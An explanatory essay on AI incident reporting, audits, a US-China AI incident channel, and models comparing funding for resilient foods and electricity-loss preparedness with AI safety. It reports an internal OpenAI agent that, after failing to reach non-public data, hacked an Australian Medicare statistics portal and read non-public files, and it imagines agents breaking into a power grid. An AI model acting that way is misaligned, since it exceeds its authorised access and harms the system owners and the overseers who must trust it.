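AI governance can also borrow another industry's rules without borrowing its regulator. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, has proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong made the proposal while arguing against calls from American AI companies to slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who is among those calling for a slowdown, also wants a law requiring companies to report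 serious incidents publicly, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). People who disagree about how fast AI should advance can evidently agree on reporting, so it is a more realistic starting point than a Halt.

However, an existing body may treat an AI incident as an ordinary case of what it normally handles. A cybersecurity team, for example, will look for the flaw that let an intruder in and repair it. It may not ask why the AI system broke in, whether copies of the system are doing the same elsewhere, or whether the developer can control it. Existing bodies can take the reports and repair the damage, but someone with AI expertise also has to see the reports.

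### Laws on audits and reports

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are closer to a nuclear regulator's than anything in the voluntary agreements. The rules mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, so it is less certain that they cover an agent that a company runs only for its own tests.

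American states have gone further than the federal government. Illinois has an AI audit law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

Amodei wants federal law to go beyond this. UA.News reports that he proposes risk assessments before each new training run and before release, audits by government agencies or licensed organisations, and independent assessors with the same access as employees. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he also supports letting the government temporarily halt a model's development, and backs bills that would tighten chip exports, including one to track chips sold abroad more closely. At the end of November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the chip measures in a defence bill. These rules would apply to both Amodei's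 company and its competitors, but large companies can usually afford audits more easily than small ones.

An auditor with an employee's access could watch how a company responds to warnings, which an outsider testing the finished model cannot do. Still, the comparison with nuclear inspection makes AI auditing look easier than it is. An inspector at a power plant knows what temperature is safe and can read the current one from an instrument, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for a model's goals. For now, AI audits can more reliably establish whether a company follows its own procedures than whether its model is safe.

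### A channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government's statement refers to "AI incidents".

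The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose AI agents from an American company break into a Chinese power grid during a test. Engineers in China would see an attack coming from American computers. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. The channel would help only if the American official who answers knows what happened, and that official would depend on the company for this information. Officials using the hotline with Moscow relied less on companies, because each government controlled its own missiles.

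Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether the agreement defines an incident and who will be at each end of the line. A stolen model, a break-in and a market crash might all qualify, and each would call for different experts. Without a definition, either government could stay silent about an embarrassing event and later claim it wasn't an incident.

Later meetings did not publicly settle these points. Bessent said on November 10 that the two countries also expected to share good practice in testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen summit on November 19 produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* said the next round of talks would be on November 27.

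Talks between the two countries' armed forces are a more developed model. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes meetings where officers review how well both sides have followed agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Diplomats could add AI incidents to these talks or hold similar regular reviews for AI. But an intrusion by an AI agent may carry no reliable sign of who is responsible, whereas a warship's crew can see which country's ship is approaching.

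### The Medicare breach as a test of reporting

OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about a break-in by one of its agents is a rare real case for testing rules borrowed from other fields. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released.

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government website, it hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files, though investigators found no evidence that it had seen anyone's personal records. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency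 responsible for the portal, on September 10.

The delay consisted mainly of the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Aviation and nuclear rules generally require a report first and a full investigation later. Airlines in the EU must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of a reportable event. American nuclear plants have between one and eight hours to report many kinds of event, and can withdraw a report that turns out to be mistaken. The next table applies several deadlines to the Medicare case, counting from an assumed start date of August 12.

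| Deadline | Latest date for notice | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours, as for some events at American nuclear plants | August 12 or 13 | 28 or 29 |
| 72 hours, as for airlines in the EU | August 15 | 26 |
| Six business days, OpenAI's target for incidents ready to disclose | August 20 | 21 |
| 12 business days, OpenAI's target for incidents needing minor investigation | August 28 | 13 |

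OpenAI's targets are for public disclosure and were reported only in September, so the last two rows show what they would have achieved if they had applied earlier. New York's 72-hour rule might have saved much less time than the EU's aviation rule, because if the clock starts only when a company determines that an incident has occurred, four weeks of validation could come first. Services Australia took only about four days after reading the email to confirm the flaw, which suggests that earlier notice would have helped establish the facts.

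No reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI could not report what it had not noticed. Besides setting deadlines, aviation uses flight recorders, and nuclear operators monitor reactor instruments continuously. An equivalent for AI would require developers to check their agents' activity within a set time. If OpenAI had reviewed its logs weekly and reported within 72 hours, Australia could have known by June 29, 73 days earlier than it did. Because there are so many runs, other AI systems would have to do most of the checking, and they would miss some incidents and raise some false alarms.

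The rule would also have to cover breaches like this one, which Services Australia classed as low in impact and which hurt nobody. A law that required reports only of deaths, injuries or major damage would not have covered it. Aviation rules are a more useful model because they include near misses, such as two aircraft passing too close. An agent that gets around a barrier to reach data it isn't authorised to see is a near miss even if the data are harmless, because the next one might reach a hospital's controls.

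Reports also have to reach someone who will act on them. OpenAI sent its email to a public address for tips about security flaws, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. Services Australia took the portal offline on September 15. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learned of the breach only on September 19, nine days after the email. Nuclear agencies avoid some of this delay by naming contacts on duty at all hours. A similar contact for AI would have saved at least a day and could have alerted the AI Safety Institute at the same time as the cybersecurity staff.

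Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the breach was a crime. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to investigate quietly before telling anyone. Aviation regulators partly solve this problem by protecting people who promptly report honest mistakes, while still punishing recklessness and concealment. Australia's government could make the same distinction in the AI safety law it is considering for 2027, with lighter treatment for a developer that reports within days and heavier penalties for one that withholds what it knows.

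## How timing and cost decide between preparedness and AI safety

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time people spend in a dangerous situation. Nuclear war is an example, because countries that keep nuclear weapons run some risk of it every year. A step risk depends on how well people manage a particular transition, and waiting longer does not by itself increase it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the danger from advanced AI comes mostly from one such transition, the arrival of superintelligence.

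Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, use a yearly chance of about 0.6 percent, in one of their two models, for a nuclear war that starts because the United States or Russia wrongly believes it is under attack. They lower the figure slightly for each year that passes without a war. If it stayed constant, the chance of at least one war in T years would be

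1 − 0.994^T

This puts the risk of nuclear war at about 3 percent over 5 years, 11 percent over 20 years and 26 percent over 50 years. For someone who puts the risk from the transition to advanced AI at 10 percent, an AI disaster is likelier than nuclear war only if advanced AI arrives within about 17 years.

A more likely disaster can do less lasting harm if people recover from it, as they might from a nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues use two estimates of how much of humanity's long-term potential such a war would destroy, 42 percent and 7 percent. Allowing for the chance of war over 50 years, the average loss would be about 11 percent under the first estimate and about 2 percent under the second.

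Timing affects the value of the work as well as the size of the danger. A food plan ready this year protects people every year until a war comes or the plan is no longer needed, perhaps because a safe AI has removed the danger. Alignment research has most of its value at the transition to advanced AI and is almost useless if it comes too late. The sooner advanced AI arrives, therefore, the stronger the case for alignment research over food planning. The division is imperfect because people can misuse today's AI systems in any year, so part of the danger from AI is a state risk too.

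### What an earlier catastrophe would do to advanced AI

A war or pandemic could also change how advanced AI eventually arrives. Beckstead (2015) considered this in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, while working for Open Philanthropy. He argued that donors who care most about the distant future should still try to prevent disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction, because such disasters are much more likely than extinction and civilisation might not fully recover from them. He thought the argument was most debatable for AI, because an AI disaster may be about as likely to kill everyone as to leave survivors.

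The simplest effect of an industrial collapse would be to delay advanced AI. The collapse would stop the production of advanced chips, and Denkenberger and colleagues, in their work on lost electricity, expect the delay to be significant. Whether it helped would depend on what survived. Beckstead thinks science relies on skills that researchers pass on in person, in a fairly small number of places. A disaster that struck those places could set science back by decades, and AI safety research could be among the losses.

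The survivors might also build AI under worse conditions. Beckstead thinks a superintelligence would be much more likely to be misaligned if less capable scientists built it in a violent world, under an authoritarian government. A powerful AI could then make that government's values permanent. But Denkenberger and colleagues point out that bad values could fade before anyone was able to build advanced AI, so a long delay might weaken this effect.

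A catastrophe might give people a second chance by frightening them into taking other dangers seriously, or by setting industry back further than science and politics, so that society would be wiser by the time it could build advanced AI. Beckstead doubts both. The 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, made people worry about pandemics but not about nuclear weapons. He also thought it was very hard to prepare for advanced AI decades ahead. That objection was stronger in 2015 than it is now, because researchers today can test their ideas on capable AI systems.

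A nuclear war before advanced AI arrives could raise or lower the risk from AI. Suppose there is an 11 percent chance of such a war, and a 10 percent chance that AI ends in an existential catastrophe if there is no war. If a war would double the risk from AI, the possibility of war adds 1.1 percentage points to that risk. If a war would halve it, the possibility of war subtracts about 0.6 points. Food reserves that kept society stable after a war would reduce either effect. Even if a war would lower the risk from AI, that would not justify letting one happen, because it could kill billions.

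Past disasters are little help in choosing between these possibilities. By the estimates Beckstead cites, the Black Death killed 17 to 45 percent of the world's population, but it came before modern science. The 1918 pandemic and the two world wars each killed about 5 percent or less. Historians also disagree about whether progress would resume after a worse disaster. David Christian told Beckstead that some form of industrialisation was essentially inevitable, while Joel Mokyr argued that it needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe.

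Older collapses provide more cases to study, but they are less similar to a collapse today. *How worlds collapse* (2023), a collection edited by Miguel Centeno, looks for patterns in societies that collapsed or overcame disasters. It includes a chapter by Haydn Belfield on recovery and existential risk. None of these past societies was close to building advanced AI, so any claim about how a collapse would affect its arrival is mostly a matter of judgement.

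### Food that does not need normal sunlight

The most detailed attempt to compare the two kinds of work concerns food. Smoke from burning cities could block the sun for 5 to 10 years after a full-scale nuclear war. The world stores enough food for about half a year. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the people who survived the war itself would starve if the darkness lasted five years. The estimate assumes trade continues but nobody gives food away or migrates.

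Storing enough food for everyone would be very expensive and take years. If governments bought it quickly, millions more people would go hungry in the meantime. Resilient foods are a cheaper backup. Mushrooms can grow on wood, factories can turn plant fibre into sugar, and some bacteria make protein from natural gas. Seaweed can grow in cold water with little light. Denkenberger and colleagues calculate that these foods could provide several times the calories everyone needs, as long as most industry still works.

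Advocates of preparing for global food shortages want to spend roughly $100 million on research, trial factories and emergency plans. One plan might explain how to convert a factory from making bacterial protein for fish feed to making food for people. The same preparations would help if world food production fell by only 10 percent, for instance because of a regional nuclear war or bad harvests on several continents. There would still be food, but many poor people might be unable to afford it.

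### How the comparison with AI safety works

Denkenberger and colleagues built two models with the same structure. Denkenberger chose the inputs for the survey model, partly from the answers of researchers on global catastrophic risk. His co-author Anders Sandberg chose the inputs for the expert model. A computer then drew a random value for each uncertain input from its range, calculated the result, and repeated this up to 32,000 times.

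The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies resilient foods and would benefit from more funding for them, sent the survey to 32 researchers. Eight replied, including two of the study's authors and four people affiliated with ALLFED, though these groups may overlap. The table gives the average value of each main input.

| Input | Survey model | Expert model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
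| Years for which the work stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the food work would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% fall in food production | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss the food work would prevent | 30% | 30% |

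"Long-term potential" means everything of value that humanity and its descendants could achieve. The survey asked respondents to count extinction, a failure to rebuild, and the chance that people would later give worse values to an advanced AI. Some of food's benefit in the survey model may therefore come from its expected effect on AI.

Both models use the same inputs for AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues average two estimates of the risk from AI. The first multiplies a 16 percent chance of existential catastrophe from any cause over the next century by AI's share of that chance, 26 percent. The second is a direct estimate of 8 percent. They give the first twice the weight of the second, so the average is roughly 5 percent.

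Denkenberger and colleagues then assume that about 500 safety researchers will be working when dangerous AI arrives, and that doubling the amount of work would prevent 3 percent of the bad outcomes, so each added researcher would prevent 0.006 percent of them on average. They raise this figure because someone who joins now may attract others to the field. They put the cost of a researcher's whole career at $6 million.

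The next table shows how many times as much good a dollar does when donors spend it on resilient foods instead of AI safety, assuming that AI safety will already have received $3 billion.

| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey model: ratio | Survey model: confidence that food does more | Expert model: ratio | Expert model: confidence that food does more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
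| The average dollar of the whole programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The 100-millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 3 | 93% |

The last figure in the expert model is 3 in the study's text but 4 in one of its tables. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

The ratios fall as spending rises because the cheapest and most useful work comes first. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1/x, where x is the amount already spent, so a dollar spent after the first $1 million is worth 100 times as much as one spent after the first $100 million. They estimated that less than $1 million had gone directly into this work, so they expected the next few projects to be highly cost-effective.

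Confidence here means the share of simulated cases in which food did more good. Because Sandberg chose narrower input ranges, confidence is higher in the expert model even though the ratio is lower. In the survey model, a few cases in which food does enormous good raise the average. The percentages also assume that the model's structure and the chosen ranges are right. Denkenberger and colleagues say that uncertainty about the distant future significantly reduces their overall confidence.

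Much of the disagreement between the models concerns the smaller food crisis. Survey respondents expected a 10 percent shortfall to destroy 13 percent of humanity's long-term potential, more than 400 times Sandberg's estimate. In the survey model, preparing for these shortfalls is therefore about as valuable for the distant future as preparing for nuclear war, but in the expert model it is about a hundredth as valuable. Eight people probably could not estimate such a number reliably.

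The assumption about AI safety research matters just as much. If doubling that research would prevent 30 percent of bad outcomes instead of 3 percent, food's advantage would shrink about tenfold, and the 100-millionth dollar would do more good in AI safety in both models. Someone who believes that alignment is solvable and short of researchers could accept every estimate about food and still prefer to fund AI safety.

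People who care only about those alive today can also use the results. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that AI safety costs $16 to $12,000 per life saved on average, assuming that an AI catastrophe would kill 9 billion people. Earlier estimates for preparing for a 10 percent food shortfall were $0.20 to $400 per life saved. The low figures come from dividing modest sums by huge numbers of possible deaths, so they depend heavily on the estimated probabilities.

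### Preparing to live without electricity

Most resilient foods need factories, which would stop if people lost electricity. This could result from an extreme solar storm, a coordinated cyberattack, nuclear explosions high above the ground, or a pandemic that kept too many people away from work. *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) had already compared AI safety with preparations for this kind of disaster.

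The proposed preparations are fairly simple. Ten large shortwave radio stations could send instructions to 4,000 receivers around the world, each connected to a laptop and printer with its own backup power. About 80 percent of the world's population would live within 40 kilometres of a receiver, roughly a day's journey without a motor vehicle. The instructions would cover tasks such as making water safe, building hand tools and adapting a car for animals to pull. Denkenberger and colleagues put the cost of the radio network at $5 million and the whole programme at $30 million to $50 million.

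They again used two models. One took its inputs from an audience they polled after giving a talk at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Sandberg supplied the inputs for the other. In the poll model, the last dollar spent on the programme was 20 times as cost-effective as AI safety, with 88 percent confidence that it did more good. In Sandberg's model, it was only 0.05 times as cost-effective, with 50 percent confidence that it did more good.

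The ratio of 0.05 and the 50 percent confidence are compatible because they measure different things. The preparations did more good in about half of the simulated cases, but in some of the others AI safety did so much more good that its average was 20 times as high. On these figures, a donor who wants to do the most good on average would choose AI safety, while one who only wants to pick the option more likely to come out ahead would have little reason to prefer either.

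The next dollar spent on preparation was 5,000 times as cost-effective as one spent on AI safety in the model with the poll, and 20 times as cost-effective in Sandberg's. Denkenberger and colleagues concluded that AI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total, but that donors should fund some preparation immediately. They also mention that people might deliberately cut the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI, but neither study counts the benefit of reserves that would make such a shutdown bearable.

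### If advanced AI arrives within five years

The most important problem with the food comparison is timing. Denkenberger and colleagues accept that advanced AI would cut short the value of food work, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better ways to survive a loss of farming. Yet they assume the food work stays useful for an average of 20 years in one model and 75 in the other.

A rough correction is to reduce each ratio in proportion to the time available. If advanced AI arrives in five years, the survey model's 6 becomes 6 × 5/20, or 1.5, and the expert model's 3 becomes 3 × 5/75, or 0.2. Assuming a higher risk from AI reduces the ratios further, because safety work then has more harm to prevent. Raising that risk from about 5 percent to 20 percent, as in the table, divides the ratios by four.

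| Assumption | Survey model: 100-millionth dollar | Survey model: next dollar now | Expert model: 100-millionth dollar | Expert model: next dollar now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6 | 400 | 3 | 100 |
| Food work stays useful for 5 years | 1.5 | 100 | 0.2 | 7 |
| The same, with four times the risk from AI | 0.4 | 25 | 0.05 | 1.7 |

This is approximate arithmetic on the published ratios, not a new run of the models. It suggests that if AI arrives early, most of the case for the last part of a $100 million food programme disappears, but the case for the first part does not. Even in the bottom row, the next dollar does more good on food than on AI safety in both models, though the expert model's margin is too small to mean much.

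A five-year wait could weaken the case for food preparations more than the table shows, because they take time. If the research and planning took two years, only three useful years would remain, and the survey model's ratio would fall from 1.5 to 0.9. But AI safety work also gets harder if the wait is short. The models count the cost of a researcher's whole career, but someone who joins the field today may have only a few years to contribute before the transition, and the table leaves out this loss.

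Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for food work. If the work is equally likely to stay useful for five years or for the full period in each model, the average is 12.5 years in the survey model and 40 years in the expert model. The ratios for the 100-millionth dollar are then about 3.8 and 1.6. Most of the value comes from the possibility that AI arrives late, and someone would have to be quite sure that AI will arrive soon to ignore that possibility.

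### What the reviewers disputed

The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research openly, chose the food study for its first evaluation. In *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, David Reinstein (2023) described the three reviews as largely positive but frank. Anca Hanea, who studies expert judgement, gave the study an overall rating of 80 out of 100, the political scientist Scott Janzwood gave it 65, and the cost-effectiveness analyst Alex Bates gave it 40.

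Bates agreed that fragile food supplies are among the major threats to humanity, but he thought it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods based on this study alone. He objected to using AI safety as the benchmark, because a mediocre food project would look excellent beside a poor estimate of the value of AI safety. He wanted the study to compare food work with doing nothing. If resilient foods would be profitable in a crisis, companies might develop some of them without donors' help.

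He also doubted that about $86 million could prevent some 40 percent of the harm from a nuclear war, partly because the study seemed to assume that factories and delivery routes would be ready when needed. The authors replied that their cost estimate was probably too low and that they had since raised it. A higher cost would lower the ratios, so their reply weakens the published result, though they did not say by how much.

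The survey drew the strongest criticism. Bates pointed out that a quarter of the respondents were the study's own authors, and that the expert model was in effect a survey of one person. The authors said Sandberg had not seen the survey model's inputs. That rules out direct copying, but people in such a small field read the same papers and may share the same mistakes. Agreement between the two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

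Denkenberger and colleagues called their result robust because AI safety became the better use of the next dollar only when they made three inputs very unfavourable to food in the survey model, and five in the expert model. Bates replied that they had changed each input only to the end of its chosen range. If the true value of one input lay far outside that range, that input alone could reverse the result.

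Hanea asked whether it was reasonable to treat the risks from food shortages and AI as independent. The reply lists several ways in which they might interact. For instance, AI in nuclear command systems could change the chance of war, and a war could increase the pressure to use autonomous weapons. The analysis omitted such effects because modelling them rigorously would have needed a much longer study. This omission matters a great deal here because food work and AI safety might help or hinder each other through those interactions.

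### Whether a backup plan makes war likelier

Preparedness can create moral hazard, where people take greater risks because they expect protection from the consequences. If leaders believed most of the world could survive a nuclear winter, they might build more weapons or be less careful with those they have. Mikhail Gorbachev said predictions of nuclear winter were one reason he reduced the Soviet arsenal.

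Denkenberger and colleagues use that history to estimate the effect. Predictions of nuclear winter raised expected deaths from hundreds of millions to billions, an increase of about 1,000 percent. Arsenals shrank by about 20 percent before the Cold War ended. The damage they could do fell by perhaps 10 percent, since the weapons that countries gave up would have hit less important targets. Denkenberger and colleagues divide 10 percent by 1,000 percent to suggest that moral hazard would reduce the benefit of food work by about 1 percent. The survey model uses an average of 4 percent and the expert model 0.4 percent.

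This calculation probably understates the effect. Leaders might reverse the whole reduction in arsenals if food plans persuaded them that a war would again kill only hundreds of millions. The possible damage would then rise by about 11 percent instead of 1 percent. This estimate is still a guess based on one period, when the Soviet Union also had economic reasons to cut its arsenal.

Moral hazard would have to be much larger to make food work harmful. If food work reduces the lasting harm from a war by 30 percent, it does more good than harm unless it raises the yearly chance of war from 0.6 percent to more than about 0.86 percent, an increase of more than two-fifths. Denkenberger and colleagues think leaders deciding whether to launch weapons would give little thought to countries that were not targets, so an increase that large seems unlikely.

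The sign of the effect is less clear for lost electricity. People who trusted a backup plan might spend less on protecting the power grid, but terrorists who wanted to destroy civilisation might not bother to attack if they expected it to survive. Denkenberger and colleagues therefore use an average effect of zero. An AI company might similarly become less careful if it expected society to cope with an accident, but neither study estimates this.

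### Whether the two kinds of work compete for money

A donor with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each cause, as well as which does more good at the margin. Denkenberger and colleagues' assumption about diminishing returns gives a simple way to estimate the split. If the 100-millionth dollar does six times as much good on food as on AI safety, and the value of each further dollar on food falls in inverse proportion to total spending on it, the next dollar does equal good on either cause once donors have spent $600 million on food.

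With the same method, the expert model's published ratio gives $300 million. If AI arrives in five years, the two models give about $150 million and $20 million, or about $40 million and $5 million if the risk from AI is also four times as high. All of these are far below the models' assumed $3 billion for AI safety. The study's favourable ratios for food are therefore compatible with spending most of the money on AI, because the first dollars given to a small, neglected programme can be very effective even if it doesn't need many more.

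Food work can also draw on money that would never go to AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues note that humanitarian aid amounts to about $30 billion a year, and that preparing for a 10 percent food shortfall would help poor people soon enough to interest ordinary aid donors. The work could use existing specialists, such as biofuel researchers who know how to turn plant fibre into sugar. These are not the people AI safety organisations most want to hire.

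According to the reply to its reviewers, the paper was meant to encourage more investment in resilient foods, not to redirect money from AI safety. Bates observed that treating the two as direct competitors makes sense only if they share a fixed budget. That may be true of a small foundation devoted to existential risk, but much less so of a government that already has a disaster budget.

Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that food work could raise money for AI safety. Donors might pay for emergency food plans now, in return for a share of what governments would save in a disaster, and later give their earnings to AI safety. But they would receive nothing unless a disaster happened and governments paid as promised. The money would also be useless for AI safety if it came after advanced AI.

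It is hard to tell whether donors have moved money from preparedness to AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute reported several years ago that donors had helped steer it towards AI, but it is only one small organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised money for preparedness through Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. Neither case shows a donor cutting one cause to pay for the other. To find out whether this happens, someone would have to follow the same donors' budgets for several years and learn what they would otherwise have funded.
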